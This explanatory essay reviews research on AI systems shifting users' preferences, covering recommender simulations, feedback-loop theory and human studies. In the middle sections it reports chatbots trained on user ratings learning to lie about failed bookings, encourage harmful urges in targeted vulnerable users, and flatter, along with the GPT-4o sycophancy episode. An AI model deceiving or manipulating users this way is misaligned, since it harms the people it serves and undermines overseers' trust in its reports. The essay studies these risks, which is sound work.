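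"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" describes a simple test of whether an incentive stays hidden. At each step, an agent can "cooperate", which loses it half a point now but gains it a full point at the next step, or "defect". Cooperating represents making a change that brings a later benefit. Always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5, but an agent trained to care only about the present step should defect.

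Standard short-sighted learners almost always defected. The result changed with population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. A learner that cooperated at the previous step has a higher score when the learners are compared, so selection favours cooperators. In large populations, learners often came to cooperate, although the reward was the same and each learner still optimised only for the present step.

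Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, can also reveal the incentive without selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, again while set to ignore the future. It usually repeated its last action, so it was often cooperating when it received the benefit of having cooperated before. This raised its estimate of the value of cooperating now, although the benefit came from the earlier action.

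As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in the simple tests, though cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with small populations. Rotation didn't work well in their simulated news recommender. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison, rotation at first reduced drift by slowing learning, but later it made the recommender more accurate and increased drift.

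In the news simulation, population-based training made users' interests change faster and further. When recommenders were equally accurate, it caused more change than ordinary training only if their accuracy was above 60%. Less accurate recommenders apparently couldn't exploit the incentive. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the results are weak evidence about real readers. But they do show that a developer can reveal an incentive by changing the training method without changing the reward.

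Selection for changing users' preferences could also happen outside the training code. Suppose a company trains a recommender to optimise only for the next click, releases several versions and keeps whichever has the most active users after six months. No version plans ahead, but the company is selecting for long-term effects on users, including any changes in what they want.

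## Do trained systems shift or exploit their users' preferences?

An influence incentive is a fact about the best policies for an objective, but training doesn't always find a best policy. If Alice's assistant never criticises salads for ten evenings in a row, it never gets the extra points for changing her tastes, so training can't reinforce that behaviour. Only experiments can show whether trained systems act on the incentive.

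### Why a system trained on reward may not seek it

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that a system trained with reward usually won't come to care about reward. Reward strengthens whatever led to it. Suppose a person rewards an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the AI's tendency to notice trash and pick it up. If the AI later realizes it could press the button itself, it has no particular reason to, because training never strengthened any thoughts about the button. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to care about buttons instead of trash.

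One reply is that training selects for systems that earn a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that correlates with reward. If the goal in every training task is also the only red object there, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much reward as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it didn't produce creatures that pursue it as a goal.

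Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will reach the best policy for its reward. Turner thinks they don't apply to real systems, because a system that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The argument concerns policy gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy towards actions that earned reward. These methods include PPO, which developers have often used for RLHF.

If this is right, we have less reason to expect assistants to invent new ways of manipulating people to get a higher score. But it offers little protection against influence that training has already rewarded. An assistant that flattered Alice by chance and got a good rating will flatter her more, whether or not it cares about ratings. Alice also tends to give good ratings when she is pleased, and an assistant that came to care about pleasing her might change her tastes to make that easier.

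Better ratings don't show that a person's preferences have changed, either. The assistant may instead have changed what Alice believes about the meals, or exploited a weakness she already had, such as a liking for flattery.

### Simulated readers who can be polarised

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender on five simulated news readers, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It made 30 recommendations to a reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned reward for clicks. The strongly left-wing reader began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Drawing on studies of social media, they also simulated polarisation, so that articles from the opposing side made readers more likely to click articles from their own side, up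 to a 75% chance.

The recommender learned to exploit this. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out the reader's politics and the second quarter showing mostly articles from the opposing side. For the rest of the session, it showed mostly articles from the reader's own side. This strategy could increase total clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles raise the left-wing reader's chance of clicking left-wing ones from 40% to 75%. Each of the eight loses 0.3 expected clicks, or 2.4 in total. Each later left-wing recommendation gains 0.35, so the recommender is ahead after seven of them. With the centrist reader, whom it couldn't polarise, the recommender kept largely to centrist articles.

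Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a learning method that provably converges on the best policy, so their result doesn't answer Turner's objection. Polarising readers also seems to have had only a small advantage, since a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten steps and then always recommended the source with the best record earned similar rewards. Even so, the recommender learned to polarise readers each time the researchers retrained it.

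In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used PPO, which Turner's argument does cover. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised engagement at the present step, with a far-sighted one. They evaluated the recommendations against users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

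| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender pushed users' preferences into one narrow region and got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one. But its recommendations were worthless when judged by the users' initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction but less far, even though it wasn't planning for any later benefit.

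The penalised recommender maximised the sum of the three measures (real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward), with random recommendations as the inaction policy. Its engagement was 30% lower than the far-sighted recommender's. It scored well on the other two measures, which is unsurprising because it was trained on them. More usefully, the penalty still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices. The recommender then scored 15.5 on the three measures combined, compared with 3.4 without the penalty.

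PPO can therefore learn to shift people's preferences, whether or not reward is the trained system's goal in Turner's sense. But Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. In both simulations, the researchers decided how easily users' preferences would change.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

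A chatbot has more ways to influence people than a news feed, because it can also argue, flatter and lie. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the chatbot towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down. The chatbot had already had safety training and at first almost always behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

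| Situation | What the chatbot learned to do | How it got better ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The user describes a harmful urge to a chatbot therapist | Encourage the urge | By exploiting a wish for approval |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking | By creating a false belief |
| The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks | By changing beliefs, so that the user tries it and enjoys it |
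| The user asks a political question | Agree strongly with the user's apparent view | By exploiting a liking for agreement |

The smoking case comes closest to changing what someone wants. Simulated users who try the harmful action have a good experience and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

In the therapy setting, they also varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, and gave them harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

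Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples made little difference in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped more. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

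Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. This fits Turner's view that training strengthens behaviour without creating a desire for ratings. The evidence is weak, though, because a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer.

The conversations lasted only one or two steps. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, training was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm. Their chatbot learned quick ways to exploit people, so the experiments provide no evidence that training can produce a slow campaign to change a user's preferences, such as criticising salads over ten evenings. They found similar harms in models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all these models are weak by 2026 standards.

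*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a mechanism for this effect of training on approval, in which flaws in human feedback can lead a model to put agreement ahead of factual correctness. There is also some evidence that training can affect real people's beliefs. Williams and colleagues cite research by Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can teach a model to mislead human evaluators about whether its answers to factual and coding questions are right.

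### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

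Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company went ahead because of the users' positive response. It completed the release on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later.

The episode shows that real users' ratings can favour behaviour that the developer later judges harmful. It doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

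It also doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. OpenAI didn't report measuring what users wanted before and after the update, and people had the update for only a few days. The simplest explanation is that many people already enjoyed agreement and praise, and the model gave them more of both.

OpenAI said in a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of but, as with news feeds, it could reward habit-forming behaviour instead.

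### Changing beliefs and values in conversation

AI systems can change people's beliefs, sometimes for the better. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which brief conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average. The reduction lasted at least two months. This is the opposite of what the system did to Bob, and the conversations may have changed only what people believed.

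Moral judgements are closer to preferences. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate, from one to nine, the immorality of acts such as promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects.

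The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the first chatbot argued for leniency, and was 6.8 two weeks later. The average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other acts didn't change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the scale's midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Random error alone would produce some movement in those directions, because a person who gives an unusually high rating will tend to give a lower one next time. In the neutral conversations, drops from high ratings and rises from low ones would cancel out, so a steady average there doesn't rule this out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses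 that excluded the problem, but only 47 people returned after two weeks, and only 26 contributed to the results for strictness. Opinions about how severely to punish the same acts changed much less consistently.

A chatbot can also affect people's values without being told to. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to support their thinking without recommending anything. The others read a fixed list of AI-written considerations.

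On a questionnaire immediately afterwards, the people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to obligations to others, than the readers did. The difference was between about a third and a half of a standard deviation, and it had almost disappeared by the next task, which nobody did with AI. In Dietrich and List's terms, the conversations may have made personal success more salient for a while without changing how people weigh their values. But a developer who collected comparisons straight after such conversations would record these temporary priorities as lasting ones.

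Effects on questionnaires don't always carry over to behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 572 people, some of whom acted as advisers. The others decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They either discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or made it without discussing it.

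People found ChatGPT's advice much more convincing than human advice, but it had no detectable effect on how much they donated. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The published statistics still allow for an effect of ChatGPT's advice, plausibly anywhere from about £10 less to £1 more than with no advice.

ChatGPT's agreeableness may explain the result. It affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how much to donate, it gave the whole £97 every time. But when it advised participants on how to divide the money, it suggested donating £36.70 on average, almost the same as human advisers did. A chatbot that adapts its advice to what people already want has little chance to change what they want, though it might make them less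 likely to change their own minds.

### What a month of conversations does

The strongest evidence that these systems change what users want comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a language model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behaviour, such as expressing feelings or showing a personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of the model. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

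Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with the relationship-seeking versions reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. At the end, their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also 5.8 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5).

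Kirk and colleagues found no matching benefit to emotional or social health. For 23% of participants, wanting grew while liking fell. The researchers estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, the estimate was one more for every 11.

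Repetition seems to have mattered, because the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on companionship intentions a month later in a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation. Letting the model remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people who intend to seek companionship may not go on to do so.

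These results make it harder to choose what a reward model should track. A model fitted to the first session would overstate the relationship-seeking versions' advantage in engagement almost threefold. Updating it with later ratings would correct the error. But if the developers measured preferences by how much people wanted to return, the same month of data could push the system towards seeking relationships.

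Kirk and colleagues tested 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. They suggest that training on ratings of single conversations may be partly responsible, since users find the behaviour most appealing at first.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI and also followed people for four weeks. Their 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day on a randomly assigned kind of topic. Before and after this period, the researchers asked them whether they would choose to talk to AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a person about them.

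| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a person, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The contrast between topics suggests that talking about personal matters caused most of the change. The groups differed at the start, although the analysis adjusted for that. Some of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out, so those who stayed to the end may not be typical.

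Much of this change may come from learning. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI system or a human stranger. Those who talked to the AI rated it as considerably more supportive than they had expected. Afterwards, 70% of them would choose AI for a similar conversation in future, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. They may have wanted the same things from a listener as before, but learned that AI provided more of those things than they had thought. If so, the conversation changed their derived preferences but not their fundamental ones.

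### Joining the two kinds of evidence

The training experiments show systems learning to influence people, but most of those people were simulated. The conversation experiments measured real people, using systems that hadn't learned their behaviour from the participants' ratings. Nobody has yet shown the whole process, in which a system trained on real users' ratings learns to change what those users want. The studies that measured what people want also covered only about a month, and people may use an assistant for much longer.

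A direct test would randomly assign people either an assistant that keeps training on their ratings or one that stays fixed. Researchers would give both groups the same facts and question them repeatedly, including some weeks after they stopped using the assistant, to separate changes in what people want from errors and changes in belief.

Such a test would have to be large. If an assistant learned to target 2% of its users, as the simulated therapist did, a study of 500 people would include about ten of them. Even if the assistant changed those people's answers by 20 points on a 100-point scale, the average would move by only 0.4 points.

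## Does retraining on influenced preferences settle on a stable target?

An assistant can change what people want without having learned to do so, because people get used to what it gives them. If developers then retrain the reward model on those people's answers, they fit it to preferences that the assistant helped form. The next version of the assistant influences people too, which affects the next round of answers. If the reward model stops changing, the developers may conclude that it has converged on what people want.

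### A retraining loop in one line

Suppose Alice's assistant decides how spicy to make her dinners. Without the assistant, she would like a spiciness of 1. But people get used to spice, so when the assistant serves $x$, her preferred level becomes $1 + \varepsilon x$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the influence. At each retraining, the developers measure her taste accurately and have the assistant serve exactly that:

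$$x_{t+1} = 1 + \varepsilon x_t$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the first dinners have a spiciness of 1, retraining raises the spiciness to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and it eventually settles at 2. If the first dinners have a spiciness of 10, it falls to 6, then 4, then 3, and also settles at 2. If $\varepsilon$ is 1.2, the spiciness rises from 1 to 2.2, then 3.64, then 5.37, and keeps rising until the assistant is making the hottest dish it can.

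The stable point is $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ that is twice the spiciness Alice would have wanted without the assistant, and with $\varepsilon = 0.9$ it is ten times as much. The developers can't see this in their data, because at the stable point the reward model predicts her taste perfectly and retraining leaves the model unchanged. Convergence therefore doesn't show that the target was right, though the target isn't necessarily wrong either, since Alice may be glad to have discovered spicy food.

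### Stable predictions and best predictions

Perdomo and colleagues gave this kind of loop a general theory. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, as a traffic forecast does when drivers act on it. Let $D(m)$ be the distribution of data that appears once developers release model $m$, and let $\ell(z; m)$ be the model's error on a data point $z$. A model $m_S$ is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces:

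$$m_S = \arg\min_m \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(m_S)}\,\ell(z;m)$$

A model $m_O$ is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that it would itself produce:

$$m_O = \arg\min_m \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(m)}\,\ell(z;m)$$

In the second formula, changing $m$ also changes the data. Retraining can find only stable models, because each round holds the latest data fixed.

The stable and optimal models can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same example could describe Alice's lunches. Let $X$ be 1 on cold days and −1 on warm ones. The assistant forecasts a chance of $\tfrac12 + kX$ that she will want soup, and its forecast changes the true chance to $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon kX$. The stable value of $k$ is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal value is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$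 are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of soup on cold days, and she wants it on 75% of them. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and she wants it on 77%. The optimal model's forecasts don't match how often she wants soup, but its squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because exaggerated forecasts make her more predictable. Optimising for accuracy can therefore reward deliberate steering, whereas stability at least requires the forecast to be right.

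Whether retraining converges depends on three numbers. The first, $\varepsilon$, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The second, $\beta$, limits how abruptly the slope of the error function changes, and the third, $\gamma$, is the least amount by which the error function curves upwards. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if

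$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Each round then multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. With squared error in the spice example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$.

Retraining can fail if the condition doesn't hold. Suppose Alice craves a spiciness of 1 whenever the assistant serves less than 0.5, and wants no spice at all whenever it serves 0.5 or more. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists. If people respond more gradually, stable points always exist, but they can be hard to find. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof that finding one can be PPAD-hard, or at least as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

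Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the influence is weak and the error function curves strongly. This is reassuring about accuracy, but either kind of model may be far from what people would have wanted without the system. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models induce. A model that has changed people's preferences and now predicts them correctly meets that aim.

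### Working back to the uninfluenced taste

Sometimes the developers can work out what Alice would have wanted without the assistant. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that each outcome has two parts: a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, and a part proportional to the model's prediction. The spice example has this form, with a stable signal of 1.

Two retrainings are then enough to recover both $\varepsilon$ and Alice's uninfluenced taste. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the assistant served 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The second change was half as large as the first, which gives the correct $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, and Alice's uninfluenced taste is therefore $1.5 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. The method also works when retraining diverges.

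But the calculation fails if her tastes also drift independently. Suppose her uninfluenced taste rises from 1 to 1.3 before the second retraining. The assistant serves 1, 1.5 and 2.05 in turn, so the second change is 1.1 times the first. The developers would conclude that $\varepsilon$ is 1.1 and that she would have liked a spiciness of 0.4 without the assistant's influence. Hardt acknowledges that the calculation needs further assumptions when the signal or the influence varies over time.

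A penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge even when the influence is strong. With a penalty of strength $\delta$, the loop becomes

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{1+\varepsilon x_t}{1+\delta}$$

and settles at $1/(1+\delta-\varepsilon)$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and $1+\delta$. When $\varepsilon$ is 1.2, a penalty of 0.5 leads to a spiciness of 3.3, a penalty of 1.2 leads to exactly 1, and a penalty of 2.4 leads to 0.45. The developers can therefore always get a stable target, but the size of the penalty decides which one they get.

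Hardt's main claim is about rankings and is more optimistic. If the system influences people's scores for every item equally strongly, retraining multiplies all the stable signals by the same factor, so the best item still ranks first. In his example, clicks depend 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on its quality, yet retraining with a suitable penalty eventually ranks items by quality.

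But people may get used to some things more easily than others. Suppose Alice's uninfluenced scores are 2 for a salad and 1.5 for a burger, with influence of 0.2 on the salad score and 0.5 on the burger score. By Hardt's formula for unequal influence, retraining without a penalty settles at $2/0.8 = 2.5$ for the salad and $1.5/0.5 = 3$ for the burger, which reverses her ranking even though the loop has converged. A penalty above 0.4 would preserve the original order, but the developers could only work out that threshold if they knew how strongly the assistant influences each score.

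### Almost any recommendation can earn high ratings

In all these examples, Alice's taste depends only on what the assistant is serving now, and she would go back to 1 if it stopped. Real preferences also depend on what people experienced earlier. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a user whose preferences carry over from one recommendation to the next. They represent both the user's preferences $p$ and each item $q$ as arrows of length 1. The user's rating of an item is $p \cdot q$, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each recommendation, the preferences become

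$$p + \eta\,(p\cdot q)\,q$$

rescaled to length 1. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, and $\eta$ sets how fast.

If the system shows the same item every time, the rating $r_t$ after $t$ recommendations satisfies

$$\frac{1}{r_t^2} - 1 = \frac{1}{(1+\eta)^{2t}}\left(\frac{1}{r_0^2} - 1\right)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, someone who first rates an item 0.2 will rate it 0.81 after twenty viewings and 0.96 after thirty. So a recommender can pick any item the user mildly likes, show nothing else, and get nearly perfect ratings. The gap between its total rating and a perfect recommender's stays below a fixed limit however long it runs.

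This weakens the case for judging a tracking target by how satisfied people end up. If people change in this way, high ratings are almost guaranteed, so they are weak evidence of how well the system served people's original preferences. Dean and Morgenstern note that boredom would have the opposite effect, but their model leaves it out.

Even recommending the best-matching item to each person changes their preferences. People with tastes near the same item all move towards it, and the differences between them disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. They propose rewarding the system for keeping users' preferences close to where they started, which requires variety. Suppose a user's preferences lie midway between two items, at 30 degrees to each. Showing only one item would pull the user all the way to it. Showing each at random half the time keeps the user near the middle,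 as long as each new item affects people less than the one before. The average rating is then about 0.87, so the system gives up roughly 0.13 in rating per recommendation to avoid changing the user.

The method requires the user's initial preferences, but each recommendation that helps to reveal them also changes them a little. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which a system can still infer them. The method counts even welcome changes as losses, as do other rules that protect a person's starting preferences.

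### An assistant that holds people back

In a model by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, the danger is that people change too little. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes an assistant that keeps a running estimate $M$ of its user's values $V$ and pulls the user towards that estimate. The user also adapts to an environment, in which the values that would work best are $E$:

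$$\dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V)$$

The dots mean rates of change. The assistant updates its estimate at rate $\lambda$, and the user adapts to the environment at rate $w$. The model's name for $\alpha$ is "alignment strength", but $\alpha$ measures how strongly the assistant influences the user.

Suppose $E$ moves at a steady speed $v$. Eventually the user and the assistant's estimate move at that speed too. The estimate does so only if $\lambda(V-M) = v$, so it stays behind the user by

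$$\frac{v}{\lambda}$$

This gap pulls the user back with force $\alpha v/\lambda$. To keep moving at speed $v$ despite the pull, the user has to be far enough behind the environment that $w(E-V) = v + \alpha v/\lambda$. The user's lag is therefore

$$\frac{(\alpha+\lambda)\,v}{\lambda w}$$

The simulations' default settings are $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$, $w = 0.05$ and $v = 0.002$. The gap between the assistant's estimate and the user is then 0.02, and the user lags the environment by 0.08. The assistant's influence doubles the user's lag, which would otherwise be 0.04.

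A developer who checked only how well the assistant matched its user would miss this, because the gap of 0.02 doesn't depend on $\alpha$. Users in the model wouldn't notice either, because they decide whether to rely on the assistant by how closely it matches them. At these settings they use it 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Updating faster, by raising $\lambda$ to 1, reduces the user's lag to 0.044.

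If the environment stops moving, the user eventually reaches $E$ and the assistant's influence makes no lasting difference. But suppose no environment pulls on the user at all, as might be true of a pure matter of taste. With $w = 0$, the two equations keep $\lambda V + \alpha M$ constant, so the user and the estimate meet at

$$\frac{\lambda V_0 + \alpha M_0}{\lambda + \alpha}$$

where $V_0$ and $M_0$ are their starting points. With equal rates they meet halfway. If the assistant starts out thinking that Alice likes her food much spicier than she does, she ends up halfway to that mistake, and its estimate of her is then exactly right. Every starting point leads to its own stable target.

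### Sudden changes in the environment

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 users whose environment changed suddenly. The full simulation gave each user 60 dimensions of value and added random exploration and a pull towards the values of social contacts. They applied a shock of 0.8 units and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as the assistant's influence grew, and was slowest when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ below 0.1.

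Another test applied a shock of 1.5 units at step 30 of 150. Users under weak influence ($\alpha = 0.1$) recovered quickly. Those under strong influence ($\alpha = 0.5$) were still poorly adapted at the end and still relied heavily on their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues describe them as trapped, but the 120 steps after the shock may have been too few to tell. At the default values of $\lambda$ and $w$, the two equations imply that a user recovers from 90% of a shock in about 46 steps with no influence, 98 steps with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 287 steps with $\alpha = 0.5$. Under these equations the user recovers in every case, though a second shock might well come before the 287 steps are over.

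The result follows mostly from two assumptions: the assistant can pull people only towards their own past values, and utility depends on closeness to $E$, which is set outside the model. Any such pull lowers utility when $E$ moves away from those past values, so the proof that stronger influence always lowers utility under steady drift isn't surprising. If $E$ stood for the views of a radicalising social circle, the same pull might protect people. The paper says that it makes no prescriptive ethical claims and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity.

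The proposed remedy also relies on $E$. When the user's values are far from those that suit the environment, an adaptive assistant would reduce its influence and update its estimate faster. It would therefore have to measure how well the user's values suit the environment, which is much harder than measuring what the user currently prefers.

### Beliefs that come back as evidence

An assistant with many users can also spread one person's views to the others. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who each estimate an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. An AI system learns their beliefs, combines them and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the system, so they count their own evidence twice. The system then learns from their increased confidence.

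Let $a$ be the weight the system gives each of $n$ people's beliefs, and $b$ the weight each person gives the system's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If $nab$ is at most 1, everybody eventually learns the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group almost surely never does, because each time beliefs pass from people to the system and back, the weight of old evidence multiplies faster than new measurements can correct it. With 100 people, values of $a$ and $b$ slightly above 0.1 are enough to prevent the group from learning the truth.

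This model is about beliefs, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to tastes because they have no true value. But a reward model fitted to people who had partly adopted its earlier outputs could double-count in the same way, and chance patterns in the early data could then have a lasting effect on what everyone prefers.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop, using a small language model to play 100 agents. The agents discussed four contested opinions with an "authority" that summarised the group's views, and they converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no fresh evidence, so the simulation shows how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is.

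Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They studied about 838,000 conversations with older ChatGPT models and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. When they followed individual heavy users, all six of their measures showed a decline in variety, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and don't know what caused the drops. People can also discuss a narrower range of topics without changing what they value.

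### Training on outputs that people picked

Some developers train generative models on outputs that users selected from earlier versions. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study this loop when users' preferences also move towards whatever the model produces. If the training data consist only of outputs that users picked, any possible output can be a stable end point, where it is the only output the model produces and the only one users want. If one output starts with a large enough advantage, the loop settles on it.

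In one experiment, about 10% of an image generator's images were airplanes at the start, and its simulated users preferred airplanes. After 20 rounds, more than 95% were airplanes. When the users started out preferring cats, the generator moved towards cats instead. These runs provide little evidence about changing preferences. The users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, or at most 18% in total, so the collapse came mainly from repeatedly selecting what users already liked.

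Wei and colleagues prove that with enough fixed reference data in training, the model and its users approach the same end point wherever they start. In an experiment where 90% of each training batch came from the original varied images, the output stayed varied whichever images users had preferred at first. The theorem doesn't cover that experiment. At the experiment's setting for how sharply users choose, the theorem would require user-picked images to make up no more than about one part in ten billion of the training data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

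The reference data that make the target unique and stable also help determine what it is, so developers who choose the data decide much of the target themselves. Wei and colleagues deliberately chose reference images that keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each above 8% of the output, although the simulated users initially wanted airplanes.

Hardt proves a related result for language models trained on a mixture of real text and their own output. The first model's influence fades even if the share of real text shrinks over time, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. Both results require data that the model hasn't influenced. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that writing with a language model changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's text, so recent human writing may not meet this requirement.

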